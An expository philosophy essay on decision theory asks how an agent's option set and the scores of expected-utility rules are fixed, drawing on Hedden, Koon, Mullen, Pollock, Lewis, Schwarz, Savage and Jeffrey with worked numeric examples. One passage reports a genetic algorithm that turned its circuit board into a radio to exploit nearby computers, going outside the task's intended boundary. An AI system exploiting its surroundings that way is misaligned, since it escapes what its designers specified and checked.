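# What "consider all the options" and "best" mean in a formal decision procedure

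## The rule written as a formula, and the two terms it leaves open

Decision theory is the study of the reasoning behind choices, particularly how an agent's choices ought to fit its beliefs and preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines an agent as an entity capable of deliberation and action, usually an individual person. The subject goes back to Pascal and Bernoulli, but most of its present vocabulary comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work of 1944 and from books by the statistician Leonard Savage (1954) and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1965).

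In ordinary language, the central rule is to consider all the options and choose the best. The formula for it takes two lines and includes one symbol for the list of options and another for the score of each option. Someone has to supply the list and the scores before anyone can use the formula to choose.

### An umbrella and a chance of rain

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses numbers to work through a standard teaching example, in which someone about to go on a long walk can take her umbrella or leave it at home. She would rather have it if it rains, but would rather not carry it if the day is dry.

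Taking the umbrella and leaving it are her options, the alternatives that the rule compares. Rain and no rain are states, ways the world might be that she does not control and may be unsure of. An option and a state together result in an outcome, whose description includes everything that matters to her. She has a credence in each state, a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the laws of probability. Each outcome has a utility, a number that represents how strongly she prefers it.

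| | It rains (credence 0.6) | It does not rain (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: utility 5 | dry, encumbered: utility 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: utility 0 | dry, unencumbered: utility 10 |

The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Taking the umbrella scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

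The table assumes that every possibility falls into exactly one row and one column, that no state rules out any option, and that a row and a column together fix a single outcome. The ranking that defines "best" depends on the walker's credences, not on the weather that actually arrives, so a walker who carries her umbrella through a sunny day has made no mistake in this sense. *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden 2012) gives a starker case: a friend has a headache, and you hand over pills that you justifiably believe are painkillers but that are in fact rat poison. In one sense you did what you ought to have done, and expected utility is a theory of that sense of "ought".

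In symbols, let *A* be the option set, the list of alternatives given to the rule on one occasion, and let *a* be an option on it. Let *U*(*o*) be the utility of an outcome *o*, and let *P*ₐ(*o*) be the probability of *o* on the supposition that the agent takes *a*. Then:

*EU*(*a*) = Σ *P*ₐ(*o*) × *U*(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*

**From the option set *A*, choose the *a* with the highest *EU*(*a*).**

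If several options tie for the highest score, any of them will do. For the walker, *A* contains two members, and the probability of getting wet on the supposition that she leaves the umbrella is her credence in rain, 0.6. Neither line determines how *A* came to have those two members. Evaluating each *a* also requires two inputs from outside, *U* and the rule for working out *P*ₐ. The rule is easy to miss because the notation marks it only with a small subscript, and because it is so obvious in the umbrella case.

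### Two changes to the table

Suppose a raincoat hangs in the hall. Wearing it, the walker would be dry but clammy in rain (utility 6) and dry but too warm otherwise (utility 7). Its expected utility is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 7 = 6.4, so the raincoat is now best. The umbrella still scores 5, and the chance of rain is the same. The best option changed only because the raincoat was added to the list. It was available all along, but the formula has no step for finding unlisted options.

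With the raincoat off the list, changing one utility can reverse the advice. If the walker minds a soaking less, so that being wet has utility 2 for her instead of 0, leaving the umbrella scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2, against 5 for taking it. She still ranks the three outcomes in the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with utilities of 8, 4 and 2 for the best, middle and worst outcomes, which make leaving the umbrella better by 4.4 to 4.

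The advice can change even when the order of the outcomes does not, because utilities record more than an order. Gambles, which Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 as a way to measure utilities, help show what else they record. Leaving the umbrella is in effect a gamble with a 0.4 probability of the best outcome and a 0.6 probability of the worst, while taking it guarantees the middle outcome. A walker with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 for the best, middle and worst outcomes accepts the gamble only if the probability of the best outcome is above one half, so at 0.4 she takes the umbrella. With utilities of 10, 5 and 2 the threshold falls to three eighths, and with 8, 4 and 2 it falls to one third. Both are below 0.4, so those walkers leave the umbrella at home.

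Doubling every utility in the original table and adding 1 turns the scores into 11 and 9 but does not change the advice. Defenders of expected utility usually hold that multiplying all the utilities by a positive number and adding a constant only redescribes the same preferences. Changes that alter the relative distances between the outcomes' utilities describe a different agent.

### Where the list comes from

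Hedden divides the question of what one ought to do into two stages: identifying the agent's options and ranking them. He observes that ethicists and decision theorists of every school have worked on the second stage and largely neglected the first. Roulette helps explain why nobody noticed the omission. Its rules list every permitted bet, the symmetry of the wheel gives the probabilities, and the payoffs are a fair guide to the utilities. Decisions outside the game don't come with a list of options.

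Hedden argues that the omission matters because the formula assigns an expected utility to any proposition, that is, to anything that can be true or false, whether or not anyone can make it true. The proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago has a very high expected utility, yet there is no sense in which a person ought now to bring it about. Picking the top-scoring proposition would not help either, because the proposition that someone found the cure and also paid $10,000 into the agent's bank account scores higher still, and Hedden notes that there may be no highest-scoring proposition. Without some restriction on *A*, the instruction to maximise can therefore pick out something impossible or nothing at all.

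Hedden counts as options only decisions that the agent can presently make. Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, rejects that restriction but keeps the division into stages. On Koon's account, a theory of options selects the candidates, a decision theory ranks them, and the agent ought to carry out the top-ranked one. Koon adds examples of candidates that every theory of options should exclude, including assassinating Caesar before he crosses the Rubicon and taking a holiday on Arcturus. Hedden and Koon disagree about what options are but share the division, which suggests that it does not depend on either of their answers.

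The formula selects the option with the largest number even if the list of options or the numbers are wrong. "Could/would/should algorithm" is one name for a program that stores some alternatives, each labeled "could", attaches to each a number labeled "would" (the payoff to expect if the program took that alternative), and then triggers the alternative with the largest number. Many chess programs roughly fit this description, and so do people when they deliberate. A thermostat does not, although it changes the temperature of a room. The definition places no condition on the labels, so a programmer can write "take the umbrella: 5" and "stop the rain: 10", and the program will select "stop the rain" without reporting an error. It has considered all its options and chosen the best in the formula's sense, but the definition gives no reason to think that the program can do the things on its list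 or that the numbers are related to what would happen if it did.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, find the same gap when they treat decision-making as an engineering problem in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. They want an exact description of a process that receives a decision problem and returns the best available decision. The obvious procedure is to calculate the expected utility of each available action and choose the action with the highest. They then ask what the available actions are, and what it means to say what "would happen" if the agent took one of them. Both questions become hard when the agent is a deterministic machine in a deterministic world, because it will take exactly one action and it is unclear which others it "could have taken".

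A list of options can be wrong even when its author is competent. Bird and Layzell reported in 2002 on a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, whose task was to evolve an oscillating circuit. It turned tracks on its own motherboard into a makeshift radio and amplified the oscillating signals of nearby computers. A simulation of the circuit board would not have allowed this solution, because it would have left out those computers. When the boundary between an agent and its surroundings is this unclear, the list of the agent's possible actions depends on where someone chose to draw that boundary.

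Soares and Fallenstein take the set of available actions as given and examine how to evaluate each one. Hedden instead examines what counts as an option, and says that his argument holds under any of the rival definitions of expected utility.

### Savage's functions and Jeffrey's propositions

Decision theorists have two standard formats for stating a problem, and they treat the open terms differently.

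In Savage's format an act is a function from states to outcomes: an assignment of one outcome to each state. Leaving the umbrella is the function that assigns "wet" to rain and "dry, unencumbered" to no rain. There is nothing more to the act than its row in the table. With *f*(*s*) for the outcome that act *f* yields in state *s*, the score is:

*U*(*f*) = Σ *u*(*f*(*s*)) × *P*(*s*), summed over all states *s*

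This separates belief from desire, since the agent has credences about states and preferences about outcomes. It also supports Savage's theorem that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, there is exactly one probability function, and one utility function up to the changes of scale already described, on which those preferences maximise expected utility. An observer could therefore, in principle, infer the agent's beliefs from the agent's preferences.

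Savage's theorem requires preferences over every function from states to outcomes, including those that correspond to nothing anyone could do. The umbrella table has two states and three outcomes, so there are nine functions, but only two appear as rows. One of the other seven assigns "wet" to both states, which means the walker gets soaked by rain even when there is none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that describing outcomes more carefully makes this worse. If lemonade is nicer in hot weather, the outcome has to read "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather", and some function must then assign that outcome to a state in which the weather is cold. Savage's format therefore defines an act precisely but counts far too many functions as acts, so the ones the agent can actually choose must be specified separately.

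The states must also be chosen carefully, because Savage's axioms are plausible only if the agent's credences in the states do not vary with the act. A smoker deciding whether to quit cannot use "lives to eighty" as a state, because quitting makes it more likely. She needs something like how her body tends to react to tobacco. Whoever draws up the table must therefore know which states are independent of the acts before calculating.

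Jeffrey's format does away with the separate categories. Acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, which philosophers commonly identify with sets of possible worlds: the proposition that it rains is the set of worlds in which it rains. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the mutually exclusive ways in which a proposition *p* can be true. The desirability of *p* is then:

*Des*(*p*) = Σ *Des*(*p*ᵢ) × *P*(*p*ᵢ | *p*)

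The vertical bar means "given that". "She leaves the umbrella" can be true with or without rain. If her credence in rain given that she leaves the umbrella is 0.6, the formula gives 4, as before. The formula needs no impossible acts, and the smoker can use her lifespan without redefining it, because the formula lets credences depend on the act.

That freedom affects the ranking. Suppose the walker tends to leave her umbrella behind on mornings when she has half-noticed a clear sky, so her credence in rain given that she leaves it is only 0.3. Jeffrey's formula then gives leaving it a score of 7. Savage's formula, with rain and no rain as the states, uses her overall credence of 0.6 and still gives 4. The two formulas always agree if the credences in the states are the same given any option, and if an option and a state together determine the outcome. Otherwise, choosing between the formulas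 means choosing how to imagine an option being taken, and that can change which option counts as best.

Jeffrey distinguishes acts from other propositions only by their being, in words Hedden quotes from him, "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". An agent has credences and desires about both the weekend's weather and what she will do that weekend, and Jeffrey's formula treats both as propositions of the same kind, as if she were viewing her own conduct from outside. The condition about the agent's power keeps the cancer cure off the list of options, but no symbol in the formula represents it.

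### A standard of choice and a method of choosing

"Consider all the options and choose the best" can be either a criterion that states what makes a choice right or a procedure that an agent carries out step by step. Much of decision theory treats the rule as a criterion, although its grammar suggests a procedure.

A walker who takes her umbrella from habit, without thinking about probabilities, meets the criterion in the original table. One who attempts the procedure but miscalculates the umbrella's score as 3 fails the criterion. Hedden says his theory does not require an agent to use it consciously. It has to guide action only in the sense that the agent is typically in a position to know what she ought to do, though she may still make a mistake or never ask herself the question. Soares and Fallenstein go further and say that nobody could run the idealised process they are looking for.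 They still want it stated, because they think a person who cannot say formally what the best decision is in theory is probably not ready to build rules of thumb for finding it in practice.

That last claim is disputable, since people chose tolerably well long before anyone wrote down a criterion, and evolution produced animals that do so without one. But chess supports the claim. The best move in a position is defined exactly in terms of every possible continuation. No player can follow all of those continuations to the end from the opening, but a program's shortcuts still approximate the definition. The definition works because the rules of chess specify the legal moves and the value of a win.

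The distinction also helps classify objections to the rule. The objection that nobody has time to list every option applies to the procedure, so a defender of the criterion can accept it. But if there is no fact about which options belong on the list, the criterion itself has a problem that more computing time would not solve.

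## Options as things the agent can do and be sure of doing

An agent can rank far more things than she can choose, as Hedden's example of the cancer cure showed. The obvious remedy is to count only what she can do as an option. But "can" has several meanings, and on most of them an agent may be able to do something without being sure that she is able. Most disputes about what counts as an option arise from this possibility.

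### The relevant sense of "can"

Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, isolates the sense of "can" relevant to options by comparing a person who falls out of a helicopter with a hiker who reaches a junction. The falling person will hit the ground whatever she believes or wants, but whether the hiker turns left or right depends on her beliefs and desires, and on how they combine into a decision. Schwarz sets aside other senses of "can", such as those in which a pianist can play the piano even when there is no piano in the room, someone with a prior engagement can't accept an invitation, and, if determinism is true, nobody can do anything except what they actually do.

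Schwarz defines ability in terms of decisions, which are inner states that result from beliefs and desires and in turn cause behaviour. A decision is available to an agent if some possible variation in her beliefs and desires would lead to it. She can do something, in the relevant sense, if and only if some available decision would result in her doing it. The definition is limited to decisions because other changes in her state of mind can bring about things she can't do. Some change would leave her believing that Sydney is the capital of Australia, for example, but she can't adopt that belief at will. A robot whose movements an engineer can predict from its design and inputs may satisfy the definition, so ability in this sense doesn't require freedom from causal law. Schwarz admits that the definition is a little vague. For instance, it is unclear whether wanting to touch a spider is a possible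 variation in the desires of someone with severe arachnophobia.

Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, separates general abilities from specific ones. The tennis player Andy Murray keeps his general ability to serve when he is nowhere near a court, but he lacks the specific ability, so serving is not an option for him. Opportunity alone is not enough either, since anyone holding a die has the opportunity to roll a six, yet rolling a six is not an option. The agent must also have a reliable record of success in similar circumstances, or it must be true that she would succeed if she tried on this occasion. Mullen leaves open which of these conditions to add because the choice does not affect the problem of options.

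### Fording the creek and trying to ford it

Hedden's main example is a hiker, Jane, who comes to a raging creek that is mid-thigh deep. She is able to ford it, but she seriously doubts that she can. She could also look for an easier crossing upstream or turn back.

Hedden gives no figures, but some make the difficulty plain. Suppose that getting across is worth 10 to Jane, a fall into the rapids −100 and turning back 0, and that her credence that she is able to cross is 0.6. The proposition "Jane fords the creek" entails that she gets across. On the supposition that it is true, the probability of a fall is therefore zero, and its expected utility is:

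1 × 10 + 0 × (−100) = 10

"Jane tries to ford the creek" leaves her success open. If she gets across whenever she is able to and falls otherwise, its expected utility is:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34

The rule selects "ford the creek" when that is on Jane's list of options, but selects turning back when "try to ford the creek" replaces it, even though her beliefs and desires are the same. With these utilities, trying beats turning back only if her credence that she can cross is above 10/11, or about 0.91. The error arises under any rule for supposition, because supposing that Jane fords the creek always means supposing that she reaches the other side.

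The same error arises in everyday choices. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, describes someone choosing between going to a film and staying home with a book. The only way to the cinema is by bus, and there is a 50% chance of a bus strike. That chance ought to matter to the choice, but it doesn't change the expected utility of going to the film, because the formula averages only over what happens if the person does go. When applied to ordinary acts, the formula needs the assumption that agents can perform without fail every act they are choosing between, which Pollock calls "action omnipotence".

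### Three requirements that pull apart

Hedden sets three requirements for anything that counts as an option:

- The agent is able to bring it about.
- The agent believes that she is able to bring it about.
- Any other agent with the same beliefs and desires has it as an option too.

Hedden requires options to be things the agent can do and be sure of doing because he wants "ought" to guide an agent who is uncertain about the world, determine when she deserves criticism, and help others predict what she will do if she is rational. An instruction to do the impossible does none of these things, and neither does one that depends on facts the agent has no way of knowing.

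Suppose first that options are whatever the agent is actually able to do. Economists commonly think of alternatives this way, as existing whatever the agent thinks about them. Fording the creek is then an option for Jane, despite her doubts, and the belief requirement fails. To show that the third requirement also fails, Hedden introduces Twin Jane, who has the same beliefs and desires and faces a similar creek but cannot cross it. If options are actual abilities, Jane ought to ford the creek and Twin Jane ought to go home, though neither can tell which of the two she is. An observer would have to predict that two people in the same state of mind will act differently.

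If an agent's options are instead whatever she believes she can do, the twins have the same options. But fording is then an option for an overconfident hiker who can't cross, and the rule requires her to do something she can't do.

Requiring an agent to know that she can do something combines both proposals, since she must then believe that she can do it and be able to do it, but this again does not meet the third requirement. Suppose that Jane and her twin are both confident that they can ford the creek, and only Jane is right. Fording is then an option for Jane alone, and Twin Jane cannot discover that it is missing from her list.

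Mullen also objects to counting as options only the acts that an agent both can do and is certain she can do. Suppose an agent can pull at most one of three levers. She is able to pull either *a* or *b* but not *c*, yet she is certain that she can pull either *b* or *c* but not *a*. Pulling *a* or *c* would be splendid, and pulling *b* would be terrible. Only *b* meets both conditions, so the rule requires her to pull it, even though it is neither the best lever she can pull nor the best she believes she can pull.

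Hedden's requirement that an agent believe she can perform each of her options is also too weak. If Jane's credence that she can cross rises to 0.95, most people would say that she believes it. Trying to ford now scores 4.5. If an easier crossing upstream is worth 6, she should walk upstream, but "ford the creek" still scores 10. Mullen concludes that an agent must be certain that she can perform each of her options, because the calculation leaves out any doubt, however small. Koon reports that Hedden gave up the belief requirement in a 2015 book, after finding no way for decision theory to account for an agent's uncertainty about what her options are.

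### Lewis's partition and Caesar's crossing

In 1981 the philosopher David Lewis defined an agent's options as the most specific propositions she can make true at will. They form a partition, which means they exclude one another and together cover every possibility, and she acts differently in each. They are the most specific in the sense that she can't make true at will any proposition that entails an option without following from it. Her options therefore describe her present action in as much detail as she controls.

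Schwarz, in *What are our options?*, shows that the definition fails because it requires options to be as specific as possible. Suppose you can raise your hand at will. Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon, and you have no control over that. But you do control the conjunction "I raise my hand and Caesar crossed the Rubicon", because raising your hand makes it true and keeping your hand down makes it false. The conjunction is more specific than "I raise my hand", so "I raise my hand" is not an option. By the same reasoning, every option must entail that Caesar crossed the Rubicon. The options then leave out all the possibilities in which he did not, so they do not form a partition.

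This fault matters when the agent is unsure of the history. If a quiz contestant can raise a hand to bet that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, an option that entails the crossing also entails that the bet wins. That option would therefore rank as best however much the contestant doubted that Caesar crossed.

Schwarz's repair is to forbid any option to entail a fact that the agent neither controls nor is certain of. A few years later Schwarz, in *What are our options? (again)*, found a hole in the repair. Bob suspects, correctly, that the button in front of him is a light switch. There are four possibilities:

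| | The button is a light switch | The button is not a light switch |
|---|---|---|
| Bob presses it | 1 | 2 |
| Bob does not press it | 3 | 4 |

The sensible options are pressing (1 or 2) and not pressing (3 or 4). The repair rightly excludes possibility 1 on its own, because Bob can't make it false that the button is a light switch. But it does allow the option that Bob presses the button if and only if it is a light switch (1 or 4). He can make this proposition true by pressing and false by not pressing, and it doesn't entail any uncertain fact outside his control. If there is a prize for pressing light switches and nothing else, this option guarantees the prize and scores its full value, however unsure Bob is about the button.

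Schwarz also thinks that Hedden misreads Lewis by taking the creek case to show that his definition counts too many things as options. If "Jane fords the creek" were a member of the partition, another member would have to entail that she is too weak to cross, and she can't make that true. Fording is therefore not an option on Lewis's definition, and in this case and many others, nothing is. One way out is to say that a person can do something only if she would do it if she intended to. Someone who intends both to raise her hand and to secure Caesar's crossing might get so distracted by the second aim that she fails to raise her hand. Schwarz grants this but regards such cases as unusual, and Bob would certainly turn on the light by pressing the button if he intended to.

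### Options as decisions

Hedden himself takes options to be decisions. At any time, an agent's options are the propositions of the form "she decides now to do such-and-such, and decides nothing else" that she can make true. Jane's options include deciding to ford the creek, deciding to go upstream and deciding to turn back. Deciding to ford the creek does not guarantee that she will succeed, so that option scores about −34.

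Treating decisions as the options meets the three requirements if an agent's state of mind alone settles which decisions she can make. Hedden argues that every attractive theory of this ability makes it depend only on her state of mind, though he does not commit to one. Michael Bratman holds, roughly, that you can decide to do something unless you believe that the decision would fail. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle supports this view. Someone offers you a large sum if you decide now to drink a mild toxin later, and will pay whether or not you then drink it. You expect to change your mind once you have the money, so you seem unable to make the decision. Other theories require a positive belief that the decision would succeed, or hold that a deep aversion to murder can make someone unable to decide to commit it. All of these conditions concern the agent's beliefs and desires.

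Hedden claims that treating decisions as options has a further advantage. Suppose you would rather stay at home than go to church tomorrow, but you believe that God punishes people who decide to stay away and forgives those who oversleep. A morning at home is worth 5, church 0 and God's punishment −50, and your credence that a morning at home would result from a decision is only 0.05. Staying at home then scores 5 − 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, more than church, but deciding to stay at home scores 5 − 50 = −45. You need the second figure because you are now choosing. The account also has consequences for sequences of acts, because you can't carry out a later decision by making one now.

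Pollock had considered treating decisions as options ten years earlier and rejected the idea, partly because the side effects of decisions seemed irrelevant. His decision to run for Congress might anger his wife and leave him feeling guilty, while running might do neither, because she would come to enjoy it and he would see that it was right. But if he can't run without first deciding to, he can't run without risking that anger, and Hedden seems right to count it. Pollock's other objection is harder to answer. People often decide to go to the shop in the afternoon, get distracted and never go. That lowers the value of deciding to go, but it seems to have no bearing on whether they should go. Treating decisions as options changes the question from what to do to what to decide, and the two questions can have different answers.

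### Pollock's change to the score

Pollock calls an act infallibly performable if the agent is certain to be able to try it and certain to succeed if she tries. Pollock finds no act that qualifies, and even simple bodily movements fail the test, as decisions do. Suppose someone offers you $10 for wiggling your left index finger in ten minutes, or $100 for wiggling the right one, which is now paralysed and may not recover by then. The formula gives "wiggle the right finger" a value of $100, even if recovery is very unlikely.

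Treating the option as trying to move a finger, rather than moving it, works in the finger example. Trying to move the right one is worth $100 multiplied by the probability of success, which beats the left one when that probability is above 0.1. But people can't always try. Suppose you watch someone throw a wooden block into an incinerator, where it burns up, and she then asks you to paint it red. Nothing you could do would count as trying, because you believe the block is gone. You couldn't try even if she had only tricked you into believing that. If the block did burn but you think it is sitting in front of a set of paint sprayers, you could try to paint it by throwing their switch. A decision always comes before the act, if only by seconds, so nobody can be certain when deciding what she will believe when the time comes to try.

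Pollock concludes that the list should keep ordinary acts and that the score should change. The score should multiply what trying an act would add by the probability of being able to try it. Multiplying the value of an act by its chance of success ignores the harm a failed attempt can do, such as a muscle pulled while failing to shift a boulder. Multiplying the whole value of trying by the probability of being able to try also discounts what you will get anyway, which can rank the acts wrongly. Suppose you will get $10 whatever you do. Act *a* brings another $10, but there is only a 50% chance that you will be able to try it. Act *b* brings another $1, and nothing can stop you from trying it. Discounting the whole value gives 0.5 × 20 = 10 for *a* and 11 for *b*, although *a* is plainly better. Discounting only what each act adds gives 0.5 × 10 = 5 for *a* and 1 for *b*.

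One more correction is necessary, because being able to try may itself be good news. Only the winner of a $20 note in a lottery can try to turn that note round in her hand, but turning it round adds nothing to having won. What the act adds has to be measured against doing nothing in a situation where one could have tried:

*score*(*a*) = *P*(can try *a*) × [*EU*(try *a*) − *EU*(do nothing | can try *a*)]

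Jane is sure she can at least step into the water, and standing still is worth 0 to her, so her score for fording is −34, as it should be. Pollock proves that this formula ranks acts in the same order as the ordinary formula ranks policies of the form "try to do it if you can try to do it". On this view, choosing an act amounts to adopting such a policy.

The drawback is that the formula no longer scores acts by what would happen if the agent performed them. Pollock also takes the set of alternatives as given. The new score can be applied to acts that may fail, but it does not determine which acts belong in the set.

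### Koon's argument against purely mental options

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a hidden intervener who watches an agent's brain and steps in only if she is about to make the wrong choice. Such an intervener could prevent Jane from deciding to ford the creek while leaving her beliefs and desires as they were. Her available decisions would then depend on something outside her mind. Hedden replies that the "ought" of rationality does not apply to an agent whom the intervener is obstructing. She can't make the decision that looks best to her and every other decision looks worse, so there is nothing she ought to do.

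Koon finds this reply too lenient. Suppose a man with some savings can decide to invest them, to buy lottery tickets or to jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel would redirect his thoughts if he were about to choose the woodchipper. He buys the lottery tickets, so the angel never acts. He still deserves criticism for not investing, despite the angel's presence. Koon reports that Hedden later limited the excuse to agents whose best apparent option is blocked. Koon therefore replaces the angel with an imp who would prevent only the investment. Jumping into the woodchipper would still be a grave failure of rationality, so the demands of rationality still apply to the man, and the imp has removed investing from his options.

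These cases show that interveners can alter an agent's options. Koon's main argument needs no intervener and has a much broader conclusion. It combines the requirement that options be performable with the requirement that they depend only on the agent's state of mind:

1. For any agent at any moment, there could be a mental duplicate of her who ceases to exist immediately afterwards, perhaps because an unseen bus hits her.
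2. The duplicate can't carry out any of her apparent options, since even making a decision takes time.
3. Options must be performable, so the duplicate has no options.
4. Any agent could therefore have a mental duplicate without options.
5. Options depend only on the agent's state of mind, so an agent has no options if she could have a duplicate without any.
6. No agent ever has any options.

The first premise relies on a standard and generous view of what is possible. Objecting to the second on the grounds that an ideal agent would decide in no time would not save the account, because the argument concludes that humans have no options at all. Hedden himself holds that ideally rational agents would need no time to satisfy the requirements of rationality, and that humans need time because they are imperfect. One of the account's two requirements must therefore be dropped. Koon keeps performability,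 because without it an agent might be obliged to cure cancer last Tuesday, and drops the requirement that options depend only on the agent's mind.

Koon thinks Hedden drew the wrong conclusion from the case of Twin Jane. Twin Jane's problem comes from her false belief that she can cross, and would be the same if Jane did not exist. The example instead supports a demand for transparency, meaning that agents should have all and only the options they believe they have. No account can meet that demand if options must be performable, because abilities depend on the next moment, and nobody has infallible beliefs about that.

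If options need not be purely mental, there is little reason to exclude bodily movements. Koon proposes that an option specifies what every muscle and mental faculty under the agent's conscious control will do over a short interval. This makes the list of options enormous. It also leaves Pollock's problem of the paralysed finger unsolved, because a movement that may fail is still scored as if it were sure to succeed.

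### Doing as much as one can of the best option

Mullen offers a solution that Koon's choice between the two requirements leaves out. Every option had to be performable because "ought" implies "can", but this principle restricts only what the rule finally requires an agent to do, not everything on the list. Mullen therefore lets the agent's certainty determine what is on the list, and changes the rule so that it requires the agent to do as much of the best option as they can.

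Deciding is part of trying in this scheme, and trying is part of acting. Suppose Barry is certain that he can pull any of three levers, of which *a* pays most, but a demon would strike him down just before an attempt to pull *a* succeeded. Barry ought to try to pull *a*, because that is as much of pulling *a* as he can do. If the demon would strike before he could decide, there is nothing that Barry ought to do. Step 3 of Koon's argument no longer follows, because the dying duplicate still has options, though she has no obligation to carry any of them out.

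The imp case is a problem for this rule. Investing is the best option on the man's list, but he can't do any part of it, so under this rule there is nothing he ought to do. Mullen adds, provisionally, that an agent ought not to take any option that scores below another. That rules out the woodchipper, but also the lottery tickets, which are the best option the man can actually carry out. Koon's account treats the two differently, but Koon then has to excuse a man who buys the tickets believing he could have invested.

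Treating options as decisions does not remove the need for a rule like Mullen's, because people make mistakes about what they can decide. A smoker may be wrongly certain that she can decide to stop. Another agent may be uncertain which decisions she can make because she worries about a demon that does not exist. Hedden restricts the theory to agents whom no demon obstructs, but this would not exclude her. Mullen nevertheless ends up treating options as decisions in ordinary cases, for the different reason that lists of overt acts give the wrong verdicts in other examples.

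### Schwarz's conditions and the marksman

Schwarz states more exactly what a good list would have to do. Under the Ability condition, a proposition is an option only if some available decision would make it true. A hiker at a junction therefore does not have lifting off into the sky as an option, however much she would enjoy it. Under the Cover condition, for anything that the agent can make true there is some option whose choice would make it true. A list that contained only "turn left" would violate Cover at a junction where she can also turn right. (A further condition, Maximality, excludes any option that another option entails.)

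Schwarz adds to these two possible conditions on what the agent must be certain of. Modal Certainty requires credence 1 that she can make the proposition true. Deliberational Certainty requires that she could rationally reach credence 1 in the proposition itself just by making a decision. The two differ when the agent faces two berries and knows that one is an edible blueberry and the other a poisonous tutsan berry, but not which is which. She may be certain that she can eat the blueberry, since she can pick either berry and one of them is the blueberry, but no amount of deliberation could make her certain that she will eat it. Modal Certainty therefore allows "eat the blueberry" as an option, while Deliberational Certainty rightly excludes it.

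The stronger condition has some support. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe observed that people know what they are intentionally doing without watching themselves, and in standard models of deliberation an agent who chooses an option becomes certain of it. Modal Certainty has less support. Its defenders say that options must be accessible to the agent, but a rational agent need not be certain even of her own beliefs and desires, and Schwarz sees no reason to demand more for options.

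Both conditions face what Schwarz calls the evidence problem. No proposition about one's own conduct seems to deserve credence 1. A healthy person is almost sure that she can raise her arms, but her muscles may have just failed, or she may be a brain in a vat with no arms. If raising her arms were an option, it would score well merely because it rules out paralysis, but her wish not to be paralysed gives her no reason to raise them.

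An example from Jeffrey illustrates the cover problem. An experienced marksman aims at a distant target, adjusting his posture and the direction of his rifle for the wind and the quality of the weapon. He has voluntary control over thousands of slightly different combinations of forces in his joints, and Cover requires a separate option for each. Yet he could not describe these combinations or be certain which one he was producing, and any description he could be certain of would be too weak to distinguish them.

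The ability problem is the same conflict as in the Twin Jane case. What an agent can do depends on her surroundings, but a rule meant to guide her should work from her own point of view.

Schwarz thinks that treating options as decisions instead of overt acts solves none of these problems. "Decide to shoot at the target" does not distinguish one aim from another. "Decide to produce this exact combination of forces" is specific enough, but suppose someone offers the marksman a prize for deciding on a particular combination. If that decision were among his options under that description, it would be irrational for him not to win the prize, which it plainly is not. An agent can also be unsure what she has decided, or whether she has the willpower to decide it.

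### Gambles and motor commands

Jeffrey noticed that choosing an option, like learning from experience, can leave a person uncertain. A glance at a cloudy sky does not make anyone certain that it is cloudy, so he proposed that experience can shift a person's credences without raising any of them to 1. Schwarz revives Jeffrey's largely forgotten parallel proposal about choice. On this proposal, an option can be an assignment of probabilities to several propositions about what the agent will end up doing, rather than a single proposition that she makes true. Jane's option would be to ford the creek with probability 0.6 and fall into the rapids with probability 0.4.

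This describes her situation well, but something has to determine which gambles are available to her. Schwarz illustrates the difficulty with a robot. When its decision module finds that moving left would be useful, it sends a command to the motors that normally moves the robot left, but a glass wall or a slippery floor may interfere. If the robot gives interference a probability of 0.2, its option is to move left with probability 0.8 and stay put with probability 0.2. If it learns that the floor is wetter, those figures might change to 0.5 and 0.5.

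A programmer could write in a rule for calculating how likely the command is to work. One such rule adds the credence that there is neither a wall nor a slippery floor to half the credence that the floor is slippery and there is no wall. With credences of 0.7 and 0.2 this gives 0.8, and with credences of 0.1 and 0.8 it gives 0.5. But a fixed rule only works for the obstacles that the programmer thought of. The robot should be able to discover for itself when the command works, so it needs to represent the command separately from the movement that usually follows.

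Schwarz proposes to supply that representation. For each motor command *X*, the robot's probability function contains a special element *X** that acts as a label. Its only link to the command is that selecting *X** in deliberation causes the robot to issue *X*. It does not mean "I move left" or describe the electrical signal. The robot assigns a probability to moving left given *X**, and revises it after seeing what happens when it selects *X** on various floors. Designers of artificial agents already do roughly this when they give a system a model of how each command changes the state of the world.

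The proposal also applies to people, who have control states instead of motor commands. These inner states direct movement, attention or commitment in line with the person's beliefs and desires. They are the "decisions" in Schwarz's definition of "can", and they need not be conscious or have content that anyone could put into words. A person's options are the labels for these states. Jane has a label for the state that would send her into the water. Given that label, her credence is 0.6 that she gets across and 0.4 that she falls, so the option scores −34. In her ordinary beliefs about the world, the option resembles one of Jeffrey's gambles.

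The labels are well suited to the three problems. The marksman can have thousands of distinct labels, none of which settles a fact about the wind or his joints. An agent can become certain of a label without ruling out any possibility about the world, because a label is not a way the world might be. Every label corresponds to a control state by construction, so the labels satisfy Ability in normal conditions.

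A drawback of this approach is that it introduces "propositions" that describe nothing. Schwarz is willing to give up the word, and says that everyday decision tables can still list "turn left" and "eat a berry", because the remote possibilities these descriptions leave out rarely change the verdict. The approach is harder to fit with economics. Economists who infer utilities from choices need preferences that stay the same from one occasion to the next, but a person's preference for the control state that produces the word "yes" depends on whether the offer is cake or mud. The labels could still help economists with the earlier step of working out which function from states to outcomes a concrete act represents for the agent.

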